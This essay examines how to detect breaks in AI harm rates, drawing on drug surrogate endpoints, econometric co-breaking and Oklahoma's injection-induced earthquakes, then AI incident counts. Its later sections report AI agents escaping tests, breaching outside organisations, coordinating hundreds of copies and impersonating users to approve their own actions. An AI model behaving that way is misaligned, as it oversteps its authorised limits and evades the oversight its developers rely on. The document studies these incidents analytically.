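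Control of AI is concentrated at first because only a few companies can train the most capable models, which makes it look more like nuclear weapons than like fentanyl. But nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Supporters of limits on chip exports think advanced chips can serve as a bottleneck, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect such limits to do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AI moves from the nuclear row of the table towards the fentanyl row within months. They argue that governments should spend those months strengthening defences, since keeping the technology secret won't work for long.

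Fentanyl shows that harm to users is not enough to make a product safer. Buyers often don't know what they are taking, and addiction makes it hard to stop, while the seller keeps the profit. People are protected when those who make the decisions also suffer from the harm, as an airline does after a crash. AI companies suffer when their product fails a paying customer, but much less when a criminal uses it against a stranger, unless the law makes them liable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to prevent many accidents and want regulation to fill the gaps.

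The hardest disagreement is over whether society could survive one large failure. Aviation became safe by learning from crashes, which works only if people survive a failure and have time to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge two ways this could fail for AI. A company could become so large that its failure causes much of civilisation to fail too, and they recommend decentralisation to prevent this. An AI agent could also escape and copy itself, which they treat as a question of whether people can control AI. They are optimistic about control, but the AI Futures Project is pessimistic. Someone who shares that pessimism has little reason to be reassured by aviation's safety record.

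### The missing cases

All four histories also come from people who survived. If a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to record it, so a list of past technologies will contain no extinctions whether the danger was small or large.

Suppose that people in each of 1,000 worlds develop ten powerful technologies. If each technology has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, about 990 worlds survive. If the chance is 5%, about 599 survive. In both cases, historians in every surviving world report that all ten technologies were safe.

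Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. On one view, survival still counts as evidence, because it was more likely if the risk was lower. A historian who began with even odds between the two assumptions would end up about 62% confident in the lower risk, which is a small shift after ten consecutive successes. On the other view, the historians could never have observed anything except survival, so they should stay at 50%.

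This problem is most severe for extinction and much weaker for smaller disasters. Fentanyl deaths, plane crashes and most wars leave plenty of people to record them, so their records can show whether the rate rose or fell. Near misses can also help. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Such episodes suggest that luck is part of the reason there has been no nuclear war since 1945, although governments keep many of them secret and nobody knows how close each one came to war.

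If AI catastrophe has no reference class, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, history can't show that its probability is either low or high. They contrast AI with asteroids, where astronomers can observe thousands of small impacts, work out how frequency falls with size, and extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. To do the same for AI, researchers would need a reliable count of small harms and a known relation between small harms and large ones.

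## What evidence can link two breaks

Catastrophes are too rare for a few years of counts to show whether their rate has changed, so researchers have to measure something else, which in medicine is called a surrogate. For example, a trial can show within weeks that a drug lowers blood pressure, but might need years and thousands of patients to show that it prevents strokes. People who infer a higher rate of catastrophe from AI capability scores are using the scores as a surrogate.

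### Surrogates in medicine

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates that later work has built on. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a measurement is a valid surrogate if a test of whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, which examined whether early relapses could stand in for later disability in multiple sclerosis, breaks this into four conditions:

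1. The treatment improves the real outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant further effect on the outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that two otherwise similar patients with the same surrogate reading have the same prospects, even if only one of them took the drug. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A surrogate that captures most of a drug's effect can still be useful, but the part it misses may be harmful.

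This happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats. Some drugs suppressed these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers recruited 2,309 patients and found a drug that suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo, so the comparison included only people in whom a drug had already improved the surrogate.

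Over an average of ten months, 7.7% of patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (56 of 730), compared with 3.0% of those on placebo (22 of 725). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

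The correlation between extra beats and death was real, but the drugs also affected the risk of death by another route, which the trial did not identify. Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra beats die, and 4% of those without. A drug that removes the beats should cut the death rate to 4%. If it also adds 8 percentage points by another route, 12% die, even though every patient's heart trace looks better. Milder harms would not have revealed the problem either, because fainting, repeat heart attacks and several other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups.

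For AI, the capability score takes the place of the heart trace, and the training methods behind the 2024 break that of the drug. Those methods raised scores, but they may also have changed the danger in ways that scores don't measure, for example by making a model's reasoning easier to monitor or the model more likely to exploit loopholes in its instructions. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use. It also describes a later approach that requires causal necessity, meaning that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. Capability scores don't meet that requirement either, since a rise in the number of agents can add danger without changing any score.

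CAST could expose a bad surrogate because 89 patients died within months. Researchers can't wait for that many AI catastrophes, so they can only check capability scores against smaller, more frequent harms, then argue that the result carries over to larger ones. That argument needs its own evidence. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied even CAST's result too broadly, to heart conditions the trial had not studied. Similarly, a proven link between AI capability and online fraud would not show whether capability affects the chance of an engineered pandemic.

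### Co-breaking and super exogeneity

Economists have a related problem, because wars, new policies and financial crises can abruptly change the relations they rely on. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, observes that forecasting theory is well developed for an unchanging world, but that much less is known about forecasting in a changing one. One remedy he discusses is co-breaking, in which two series each have a break but some combination of them has none. Hendry and Massmann (2007), in *Co-breaking*, review the research on co-breaking and stress its importance for policy analysis.

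In the invented example below, capability (C) grows by 8 points a year until year 3 and by 15 points a year after that. One harm series (H) speeds up in proportion, and the other (U) does not.

| Year | C | H | H − 0.5C | U | U − 0.5C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 108 | 64 | 10 | 64 | 10 |
| 3 | 116 | 68 | 10 | 68 | 10 |
| 4 | 131 | 75.5 | 10 | 72 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 146 | 83 | 10 | 76 | 3 |

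The two harm series are identical until year 3, and both seem to follow capability closely. Any two steady trends look related. We can tell which harm series moves with capability only when capability breaks, so a break lets us test the link.

A single shared break is still weak evidence. If harm and capability bend at the same date, some weight on capability will always make the two bends cancel, whatever their sizes. The test is informative only if the weight is estimated from other data. Here the weight of 0.5 comes from the years before the break, when harm rose by 4 points for every 8 points of capability. A weight could also come from an earlier break. For example, researchers could estimate it from the 2024 break in capability and test it on the late-2025 break at Anthropic, but they would need to know which harms involved Anthropic's models.

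If better defences offset a break in attacks, as sceptics expect, that would also be a form of co-breaking, because the breaks in attacks and defences would cancel out in the number of successful attacks. Researchers could then detect the effect of capability on attackers only by measuring attacks and defences separately.

Super exogeneity concerns whether a relation survives a change in one of the things it relates. Engle and Hendry (1990), in *Testing Super Exogeneity and Invariance in Regression Models*, deal with how to test for it. Suppose that

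H = a + bC + random error.

If capability starts growing faster while a and b stay the same, the relation is stable, and one can use it to predict what a further acceleration would do. CAST showed that the link between extra heartbeats and death was not stable in this sense. Doctors had observed it in patients whose extra beats were not suppressed, and it no longer held once drugs suppressed them.

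To apply the idea to AI, a researcher could estimate the relation between capability and a frequent harm, such as computer intrusions, using data up to September 2024. They would then use it to predict later harm from later capability scores, and compare the predictions with what happened. In the table, a relation fitted to the first three years predicts a harm score of 83 in year 5, which is correct for H and 7 points too high for U.

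The relation between AI capability and harm is likely to shift, because banks add checks when fraud rises, developers block accounts, and attackers who had ignored AI take it up once it becomes useful enough. A failed prediction would rule out carrying the old relation forward, but it would not show that capability is harmless, because its effect could have become weaker or stronger.

### How injection caused earthquakes in Oklahoma

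Earth scientists have convincingly linked two breaks in at least one case. In central Oklahoma, oil companies brought up about ten gallons of salty water with each gallon of oil. They disposed of the water in the Arbuckle Group, a layer of rock so permeable that water could often be poured down a well without pumping. The layer rests on much older basement rock. Disposal nearly doubled between 2004 and 2008 and later rose much further.

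North-central Oklahoma had about one earthquake of magnitude 3 or more per year before 2009 and about 900 in 2015, according to *The surge of earthquakes in Central Oklahoma has features of reservoir-induced seismicity*. *Physics-based forecasting of man-made earthquake hazards in Oklahoma and Kansas* (Langenbruch, Weingarten and Zoback, 2018) also includes southern Kansas and counts 943 that year. It equates about six years of this activity with more than 2,000 years of natural earthquakes.

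The mechanism is well understood. A fault is a crack in rock, and friction keeps its two sides from sliding past each other. It slips when

τ > μ(σ − p),

where τ is the stress pushing the sides along the crack, σ is the stress clamping them together, p is the pressure of water in the rock's pores, and μ measures friction. Injected water raises p and so loosens the clamp. With invented values of μ = 0.6, σ = 150 megapascals and p = 60, the fault can resist 54 megapascals. If p rises by 0.1, or about one atmosphere, the resistance falls to 53.94. A fault already under 53.95 megapascals then slips, while one under 50 stays where it is.

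A small change in pressure can trigger an earthquake only on a fault that was already close to slipping, which explains why most injection wells have no large earthquakes near them. Yet Science in the Classroom's *Quake, rattle, and roll* reports that at least half of the earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in the interior of the United States over one decade struck where injection might have caused them.

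The earthquakes also matched the injection in place and time, once researchers allowed for how water pressure spreads. Changes in injection took several months to affect earthquakes in the basement rock. Near Jones, earthquakes spread outwards by 100 to 150 metres a day during 2010, broadly in line with the modelled pressure, and eventually reached about 35 kilometres from the largest wells. But in some small areas, injection and earthquakes seemed unrelated, and their peaks were up to ten years apart. Langenbruch and colleagues found that pressure from large wells outside those areas explained the mismatch. Comparing wells and earthquakes only within each area could have missed the link.

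The team also made yearly forecasts, calibrating each only on earlier earthquakes. Of the 65 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more between January 2015 and May 2018, 64 struck where the model had given at least a 10% chance of one nearby that year. The match in timing is a weaker test because the team chose the permeability of the basement rock that made modelled pressure best fit the earthquake record, although that value is consistent with direct measurements.

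The number of earthquakes depended strongly on the amount of water. In the earthquake model, the chance of triggering one rises with the square of the speed at which pressure increases, so pressure that builds twice as fast causes four times as many earthquakes per month. Because it reaches any given level in half the time, the total number of earthquakes by then doubles. This corresponds to ζ = 2 in the model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner described earlier, where speed itself adds to total risk. Because of differences in local geology, the same rise in pressure caused about a hundred times as many earthquakes in the most susceptible places as in the least.

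### What happened when injection fell

On 18 March 2015, the state regulator, the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, directed well operators in part of central Oklahoma to reduce wastewater disposal. It later called for a 40% cut from 2014 volumes by mid-2016. Market conditions were also reducing oil production and therefore wastewater. By March 2018, injection was about 50% below its peak, and the earthquake rate had fallen by about 80%.

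Because regulation and market forces overlapped, it is hard to say how much the regulator achieved. The overlap matters less for whether injection causes earthquakes, since oil prices are unlikely to affect earthquakes except by changing what companies do underground.

A change in injection depth gave a sharper test. From 2015, regulators made operators fill the bottoms of some wells with cement so that the water entered shallower rock, farther from the basement. In *Reduced injection rates and shallower depths mitigated induced seismicity in Oklahoma*, Skoumal, Barbour and colleagues (2024) found that their models fitted the earthquake record best when the models included only the water entering the lower Arbuckle Group. They estimated that earthquakes in 2024 would have been 4.4 times as frequent without the cement, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Plugged wells and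 reduced injection lower induced earthquake rates in Oklahoma* (2024). That figure comes from a model, because nobody can observe the earthquake rate without the cement.

Looking for an effect too soon can give the wrong answer. Kresin, Clark and colleagues (2026) studied the first 100 days after the March 2015 directive in *Causal inference for spatiotemporal point processes in the presence of outcome spillover*. When they attributed each earthquake to the regulated or unregulated area where it struck, the directive appeared to have prevented 341 earthquakes. But earthquakes can trigger others across the boundary between these areas. After accounting for this, they estimated that there were 118 more earthquakes than there would have been without the directive. They interpret this as little or no short-term benefit and warn against drawing conclusions too early. Pressure takes months to spread,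 so an immediate fall would have been surprising.

Some of the later decline might have happened anyway. *Growth and stabilization of induced seismicity rates during long-term, low-pressure fluid injection* finds that the number of earthquakes per volume injected tends to stabilize even at sites where nobody intervened. But the link between injection and earthquakes also holds in the Raton Basin of Colorado and New Mexico, where *Mitigation and optimization of induced seismicity using physics-based forecasting* (2024) finds that falling injection accounts well for the decline in earthquakes from 2016 to 2022.

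The danger of earthquakes also continued after injection was cut. A magnitude 5.1 earthquake struck near Prague, Oklahoma, in 2024 while injection was declining, as *Aftershocks and Ongoing Evolution of Seismicity Surrounding the Damaging 2024 M5.1 Prague* notes.

### Forecasting after the break

The US Geological Survey's national earthquake hazard map covers the next 50 years, the average lifetime of a building. This makes sense for natural earthquakes, whose long-run rate hardly changes. But companies and regulators can change the rate of injection-induced earthquakes within months, so in 2016 the agency issued a separate one-year forecast. It did so again in 2017 and 2018, relying mainly on earthquakes from the previous year.

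A forecast for 2017 based on the earthquake frequency before about 2008 would have been far too low. Petersen, Mueller and colleagues (2017), in *2017 One-Year Seismic Hazard Forecast for the Central and Eastern United States*, put the hazard for 2017 at hundreds of times its level before about 2008, even though earthquakes had already become less frequent than in 2015. A one-year forecast still assumes that companies will operate as they did the year before. For this reason, *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* argues that forecasters should relate induced earthquakes to industrial operations rather than to calendar years.

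Damaging earthquakes were too rare to show quickly whether their own rate had changed, but seismologists could use the small ones. The Gutenberg–Richter law, a relation found in earthquake records around the world, gives the expected number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M as

N = 10^(a − bM).

The value of a sets the overall number of earthquakes, and b sets how quickly they become rarer with size. If b is 1, each one-unit increase in magnitude makes them ten times rarer.

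Langenbruch and colleagues forecast about 190 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more for 2018, and a 32% chance of at least one of magnitude 5 or more. That chance corresponds to an expected 0.39 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, or about one for every 490 of magnitude 3 or more, which implies a b of about 1.35. If b had been 1, the same forecast of 190 earthquakes would have implied 1.9 of magnitude 5 or more and an 85% chance of at least one. Forecasters therefore need to know the value of b as well as the form of the law.

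A change in rate shows up much sooner in small events than in large ones. If earthquakes of every size became half as frequent, the expected number of magnitude 3 earthquakes in a year would fall from 190 to 95, and the change would be obvious within that year. The chance of a year without a magnitude 5 earthquake would rise only from 68% to 82%, so a year without one would be very weak evidence of a change.

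The law describes a region's earthquakes as a whole and can't be used to predict each large one. Pawnee's magnitude 5.8 earthquake in September 2016, the largest recorded by instruments in Oklahoma, was not part of a series of magnitude 4 earthquakes, according to *The Pawnee earthquake as a result of the interplay among injection, faults*. Oklahoma had three earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more that year, even though its total number of earthquakes was falling. Three events are too few to contradict the law, but they show that a fall in small harms doesn't guarantee a year without a large one.

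### Six tests for AI

The Oklahoma case suggests six tests for a claimed link between AI capability and harm.

1. Mechanism: researchers should be able to describe each step from a more capable model to the harm, and check the steps separately. Physicists can measure the friction of rock without waiting for an earthquake. Similarly, researchers can give some volunteers AI help with one step of an attack, chosen at random, and see whether they do better than the rest. Most of the existing evidence of this kind concerns computer attacks and biological weapons.

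2. Timing: harm should rise after better models reach the people who might misuse them, and it should rise first where those people use them. Researchers should state the expected delay in advance, because almost any two rising series will match if they can choose the delay afterwards. The slow uptake of reasoning models, for instance, would make them an unlikely cause of any jump in everyday harms in September 2024.

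3. Response to amount: larger gains in capability, or heavier use of capable models, should bring more harm. The increase need not be proportional, as the squared relation in Oklahoma shows. Comparing models released at about the same time would help to separate the effect of capability from other changes in the world.

4. Exposure: suppose AI-assisted intrusions rise from 100 to 300 a year while the use of AI doubles. Greater use alone would produce 200, so better models could account for at most the remaining 1.5-fold increase, if each use carries the same risk as before. Someone estimating the total danger should still use the full threefold rise.

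5. Reversal: harm should fall, after a suitable delay, when a developer withdraws a model or blocks a dangerous use. Attackers who switch to another model would hide the effect. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so for open models researchers may have to look instead at what happens when defenders fix the weakness that attackers were using.

6. Relation between small and large events: researchers need counts of harm across a wide range of sizes, and evidence that the same process produces both ends of the range. Ordinary scams and engineered pandemics come from different processes, so counting scams cannot show how likely a pandemic is. Even within one kind of harm, AI could change how quickly events become rarer with size, much as a different b would change an earthquake forecast.

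Timing is the weakest test on its own, because much else about AI has also changed since 2024, including spending, public attention and the number of users. Reversal is a stronger test, since few rival explanations predict that harm will fall when one model disappears. Both tests depend on good records. Langenbruch and colleagues had injection volumes reported for 809 wells and a catalogue of every widely felt earthquake in the region, but researchers have no records as complete for AI.

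A danger with a threshold, such as an AI system's escape from its developers' control, would be the hardest to test. Until AI crosses the threshold, researchers have no escapes to time, compare with the amount of use, or reverse. Smaller incidents might not be similar enough to an escape to serve as evidence. Researchers would have to rely on mechanism, by testing whether systems can carry out each step of an escape.

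## Counts of AI incidents

A few public collections of AI incidents are the closest equivalent to Oklahoma's earthquake catalogue, and their totals are rising. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which anyone can contribute to, listed 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026).

These figures show fast growth but no break. The count rose by 56% in 2024 and by 55% in 2025, and *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) gives a rate of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The yearly increase rose from 84 incidents to 129, as happens in any series that grows by a steady percentage. The growth rate of incidents stayed roughly the same while capability scores began rising faster. However, a few annual totals could reveal only a large break, and the late-2025 acceleration at Anthropic is too recent to show in them.

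Where incident counts did accelerate, they did so before reasoning models arrived in September 2024. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) pooled 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases. The numbers were low and flat until the mid-2010s, rose sharply from about 2020 and rose even faster after 2022. That timing fits the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 better than the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests that wider access mattered more than the later gains in test scores.

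The AI Incident Database (AIID) has grown faster in 2026 than in 2025, when it averaged 30 incidents a month. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 109 new entries from February to April, or about 36 a month. Between the end of April and 19 September, the highest incident number in the database rose from 1470 to 1697, or about 48 a month. But some new entries describe older events, such as a knife attack from 2024 and the arrest of a police officer in 2022, both added in September.

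### Three ways of collecting cases

An incident enters AIID only if a journalist covers it and somebody then submits the story. AIID's editors combine reports of the same event into one entry.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger, mostly automatic tally. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service sorts more than 150,000 articles a day into events. Language models then classify the AI-related events as incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have caused harm) or unrelated news. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports a monthly count of 435 at the start of 2026 and an average above 300 over recent months. The OECD's own page gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of incidents and hazards per day, or about 300 and 900 a month.

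The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience with British government funding, counts a narrower set of cases, those with clear evidence that an AI system schemed or behaved in a related way. Its cases come from posts on X, mostly by software developers describing their own work. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice June's number, and more than 1,600 for the year by late August. In one case, an agent removed a gym member from the waiting list for a popular class to get its own user a place. The Observatory began only in November 2025, so it has no count from before the capability breaks.

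### What moves a count besides danger

A count of reported incidents is the product of three things:

reported incidents = share of incidents reported × amount of use × incidents per use

If AI use rose by 30% and the share of incidents that people report rose by 20%, the count would rise by 56%, the same as AIID's growth in 2024, even if AI had become no more dangerous to use. These two percentages are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI as a whole.

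*The Watchtower Imperative* calls the totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires them to report only the most serious ones. As with the estimates of training compute, a constant error would not hide a break, but the share of incidents that gets reported probably changes over time. Daniel Atherton, who edits AIID, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The Observatory's July figure has a similar weakness. News of the attack on Hugging Face broke in the middle of that month, and people who had just read about it may have been more likely to notice misbehaviour by their own agents and post about it.

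OECD (2026) tried to remove the effect of attention by dividing the number of incidents and hazards by the amount of news about AI. The number rose, but the share of AI-related events that were incidents or hazards stayed stable. This is only weak evidence against a surge in danger, because news about AI also grows as more people use it. If use, news and harm all doubled, the share would not change.

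Because some incidents are added late, the count for the most recent year is too low at first. Voice&Data (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025 in AIID, 16 fewer than the usual figure. Late entries or a different way of counting could explain the gap. A count of 346 would put growth in 2025 at 48%, which would look like a slowdown. The delay also depends on the kind of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reports of incidents with self-driving cars arrived after 170 days on average, while the median delay for deepfakes (fake video, images or audio of real people) has been one day since 2021.

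Automated collection can produce a false break. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024, two months after the first reasoning models came out, and began re-labelling older cases with them. Until it has finished, a jump at that date could come from the change in method. The OECD's monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days and is likely to record later ones as a separate event, so a case that stays in the news for months, such as a lawsuit, may count several times.

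Self-driving cars are a rare case where a press-based count can be checked against a better one. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID's entries from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't raise it above 0.20. They also searched both records for breaks. AIID had three and the official record had five, but only two dates matched, so an analyst using only AIID would have missed three changes in the number of collisions and found one that isn't in the official record.

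Company filings would be another independent source, but researchers in a 2026 study could identify only 4 of 307 AI incidents (1.3%) in them.

### Dividing harm by use

To tell whether AI has become more dangerous or is only more widely used, one has to divide the harm by the use that could have led to it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) does this for American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

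| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Harmful conversations (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| All conversations on the subject (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of database entries rose sixfold and the estimated harm rose by two thirds, while the harm per conversation fell by almost half. Someone who saw only the number of entries would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous.

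The estimates are rough and come mainly from OpenAI's figures on how often ChatGPT users raise the subject and how its models respond, which the team extended to every other chatbot. The team assumed that 60% of ChatGPT's responses were undesirable until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year, so the fall in harm per conversation depends heavily on OpenAI's account of its own improvement. After allowing for errors, the team gave a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use rose and a 10% chance that both rose. In the remaining cases, the trends were too close to flat to classify.

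Their search also shows that entries in a database can differ greatly in what they describe. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests and three summarised many cases at once. Together, the entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 people, almost all from two of the summaries. The OECD monitor had 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the team removed duplicates and summaries, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

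AIID's count of self-driving car incidents was flat between December 2020 and November 2024 while miles driven rose, so incidents per mile fell. The decline was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The measure of use has to match the harm. Dividing all of AIID's incidents by the number of chatbot users would make little sense, because 179 of the 346 in Cybernews's tally involved deepfakes. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open software projects as a stand-in, and Google searches as a measure of attention. The raw count surged in 2023, but after adjustment the break moved back to March 2022, and the series stayed at its higher level for the remaining 43 months. The team links the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared in 2023, too late to explain a break in March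 2022. This harm series broke about two years before the capability scores did.

The adjustment works worst for the harms most relevant to catastrophe, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify either trend.

### Mild and severe incidents

A count could also grow because people report more trivial cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* can be used to check this, because it uses a language model to rate the severity of harm in each AIID incident from the reports. The tracker now uses 13 categories of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, and five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic, according to the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*.

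Incidents with moderate or high harm scores in several categories increased every year from 2012. They almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, growing faster than AIID as a whole, which grew by 56%. But this group includes both moderate and severe harm, so its growth doesn't prove that severe incidents increased. For harm from toxic and malicious content, the MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds fewer negligible ratings each year over seven years.

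Better reporting could explain some of this. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which uses the tracker's data from June 2026, explains that each incident has separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The model has more kinds of harm to find or infer in a long news story than in a short one, so fuller coverage alone might move an incident into the more serious group. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks readers to treat the trends as indicative and to check them with further analysis.

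Much of the growth comes from people who misuse AI deliberately. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors rose eightfold in the three years from 2022, equivalent to doubling every year, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents, so the trend in AIID's total largely reflects deepfakes and scams.

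"Severe" also covers a very wide range. In a version of the scale from NIST, the US standards agency, one to 99 deaths count as substantial harm, 100 to a million as severe, and more than a million as catastrophic. No AI incident has come near the top level, let alone Steinhardt's threshold. The severity data therefore show growth in harms such as injuries, financial losses and small numbers of deaths, but they include no catastrophes, so they cannot show a change in the rate of catastrophes.

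### Agents that left their tests

The incidents that most resemble the start of a catastrophe came from AI laboratories' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 agents coordinated through a message board they had set up, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*. Anthropic then disclosed three cases of Claude models getting out of test environments. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the models reached three real organisations and that one model published harmful code that ran on 15 systems. In a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models from both companies directed a hacking campaign at real people.

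Nobody had authorised these actions against outside systems. The known harms were intrusions, the cost of investigating and repairing them, and some disruption at the laboratories. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for two weeks. None of the incidents caused losses anywhere near a catastrophic scale.

On one reading, these are a new kind of precursor, because older models could not have kept up a multi-stage attack for days or divided the work among hundreds of copies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that models from two companies broke through their limits within a short period, and raises the question of whether the leading laboratories have crossed a shared capability threshold. If they have, the danger may have risen suddenly without an earlier bend in the incident counts, as in the threshold case described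 above.

On the other reading, testing caused the events. Developers had told the agents to attack computer systems, and faulty barriers let them reach real ones. METR's investigation found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring program worked, a goal that existed only because of the test. The events also cluster in time partly because of when they were detected. Profile.ru's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its models after OpenAI's disclosure, and the tests it checked went back to April. Had Anthropic checked earlier, the cases would have been spread over several months.

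The two readings answer different questions, and good evidence supports both. The incidents show that current agents can carry out several steps of an escape or attack outside the laboratory, which no benchmark score could have established as firmly. This supports the mechanism linking capability to harm, but the incidents provide much less evidence about the rate. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many test runs took place, how many had faulty barriers, and how older models behaved in similar conditions.

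The Observatory's cases suggest that agents also misbehave outside tests, which weakens the testing explanation. The cases come from ordinary use, and in some of them agents imitated their users to approve their own actions. Most did little damage, but Profile.ru reports that a growing share involve serious deception or deliberate violation of people's goals. The trend is based on less than a year of posts on X.

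### Whether small incidents predict large ones

Some warning systems assume that small incidents predict large ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed signs of lost control. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same problem. The institute places the summer's incidents at Level 2. The levels are a reasonable way to organise evidence, but nobody has shown how often Level 2 leads to anything worse, or how soon.

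Știrile ProTV reports that OpenAI staff noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour among the company's most advanced agents a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This is one case in which a minor warning preceded a much larger incident. But investigators went looking for earlier signs after the attack, and we don't know how many similar signs at OpenAI or elsewhere were not followed by an incident. If such signs appear every week, finding some before an attack is little evidence that they predict one.

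An older set of ratings in the AI Incident Database has 46 negligible incidents, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, so each class is roughly half the size of the one below. Extending this pattern to catastrophes, as seismologists do from small earthquakes to large ones, would be a mistake because the classes are not equal steps on any scale and the entries mix unrelated kinds of harm. The press also covers severe incidents more readily than mild ones, which makes severe incidents look relatively more common than they are.

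A small incident can also make a large one less likely. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Uber suspended its self-driving tests at once, regulators investigated, and AIID's count of self-driving incidents returned to its usual level within a year. The count of deepfake incidents did not return to its earlier level, because thousands of people already had copies of the software and no company could withdraw it. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Uber's, since each company can stop its own agents. But a company has to notice a problem before it can correct it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do.

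The laboratories are also best placed to measure how small incidents relate to large ones. They can count every run of an agent, every minor violation of its instructions and every serious breach, and check whether versions that commit minor violations more often also commit serious breaches more often. The Observatory's staff want governments to require this monitoring and make companies publish the results.

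## Computer attacks and biological weapons

Researchers who count incidents start with the harm and then have to work out how much of it AI caused. For computer attacks and biological weapons, researchers have also started with what a model can do and tried to trace the steps from a test score to real damage. Computer attacks are common enough to leave plenty of records, but biological attacks are so rare that researchers depend on laboratory experiments and expert judgement.

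### Tests of hacking skill

AISI measures a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software tasks, but requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The tasks are self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, equivalent to 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether these two models are an isolated jump (a level break) or part of a new, faster trend (a slope break).

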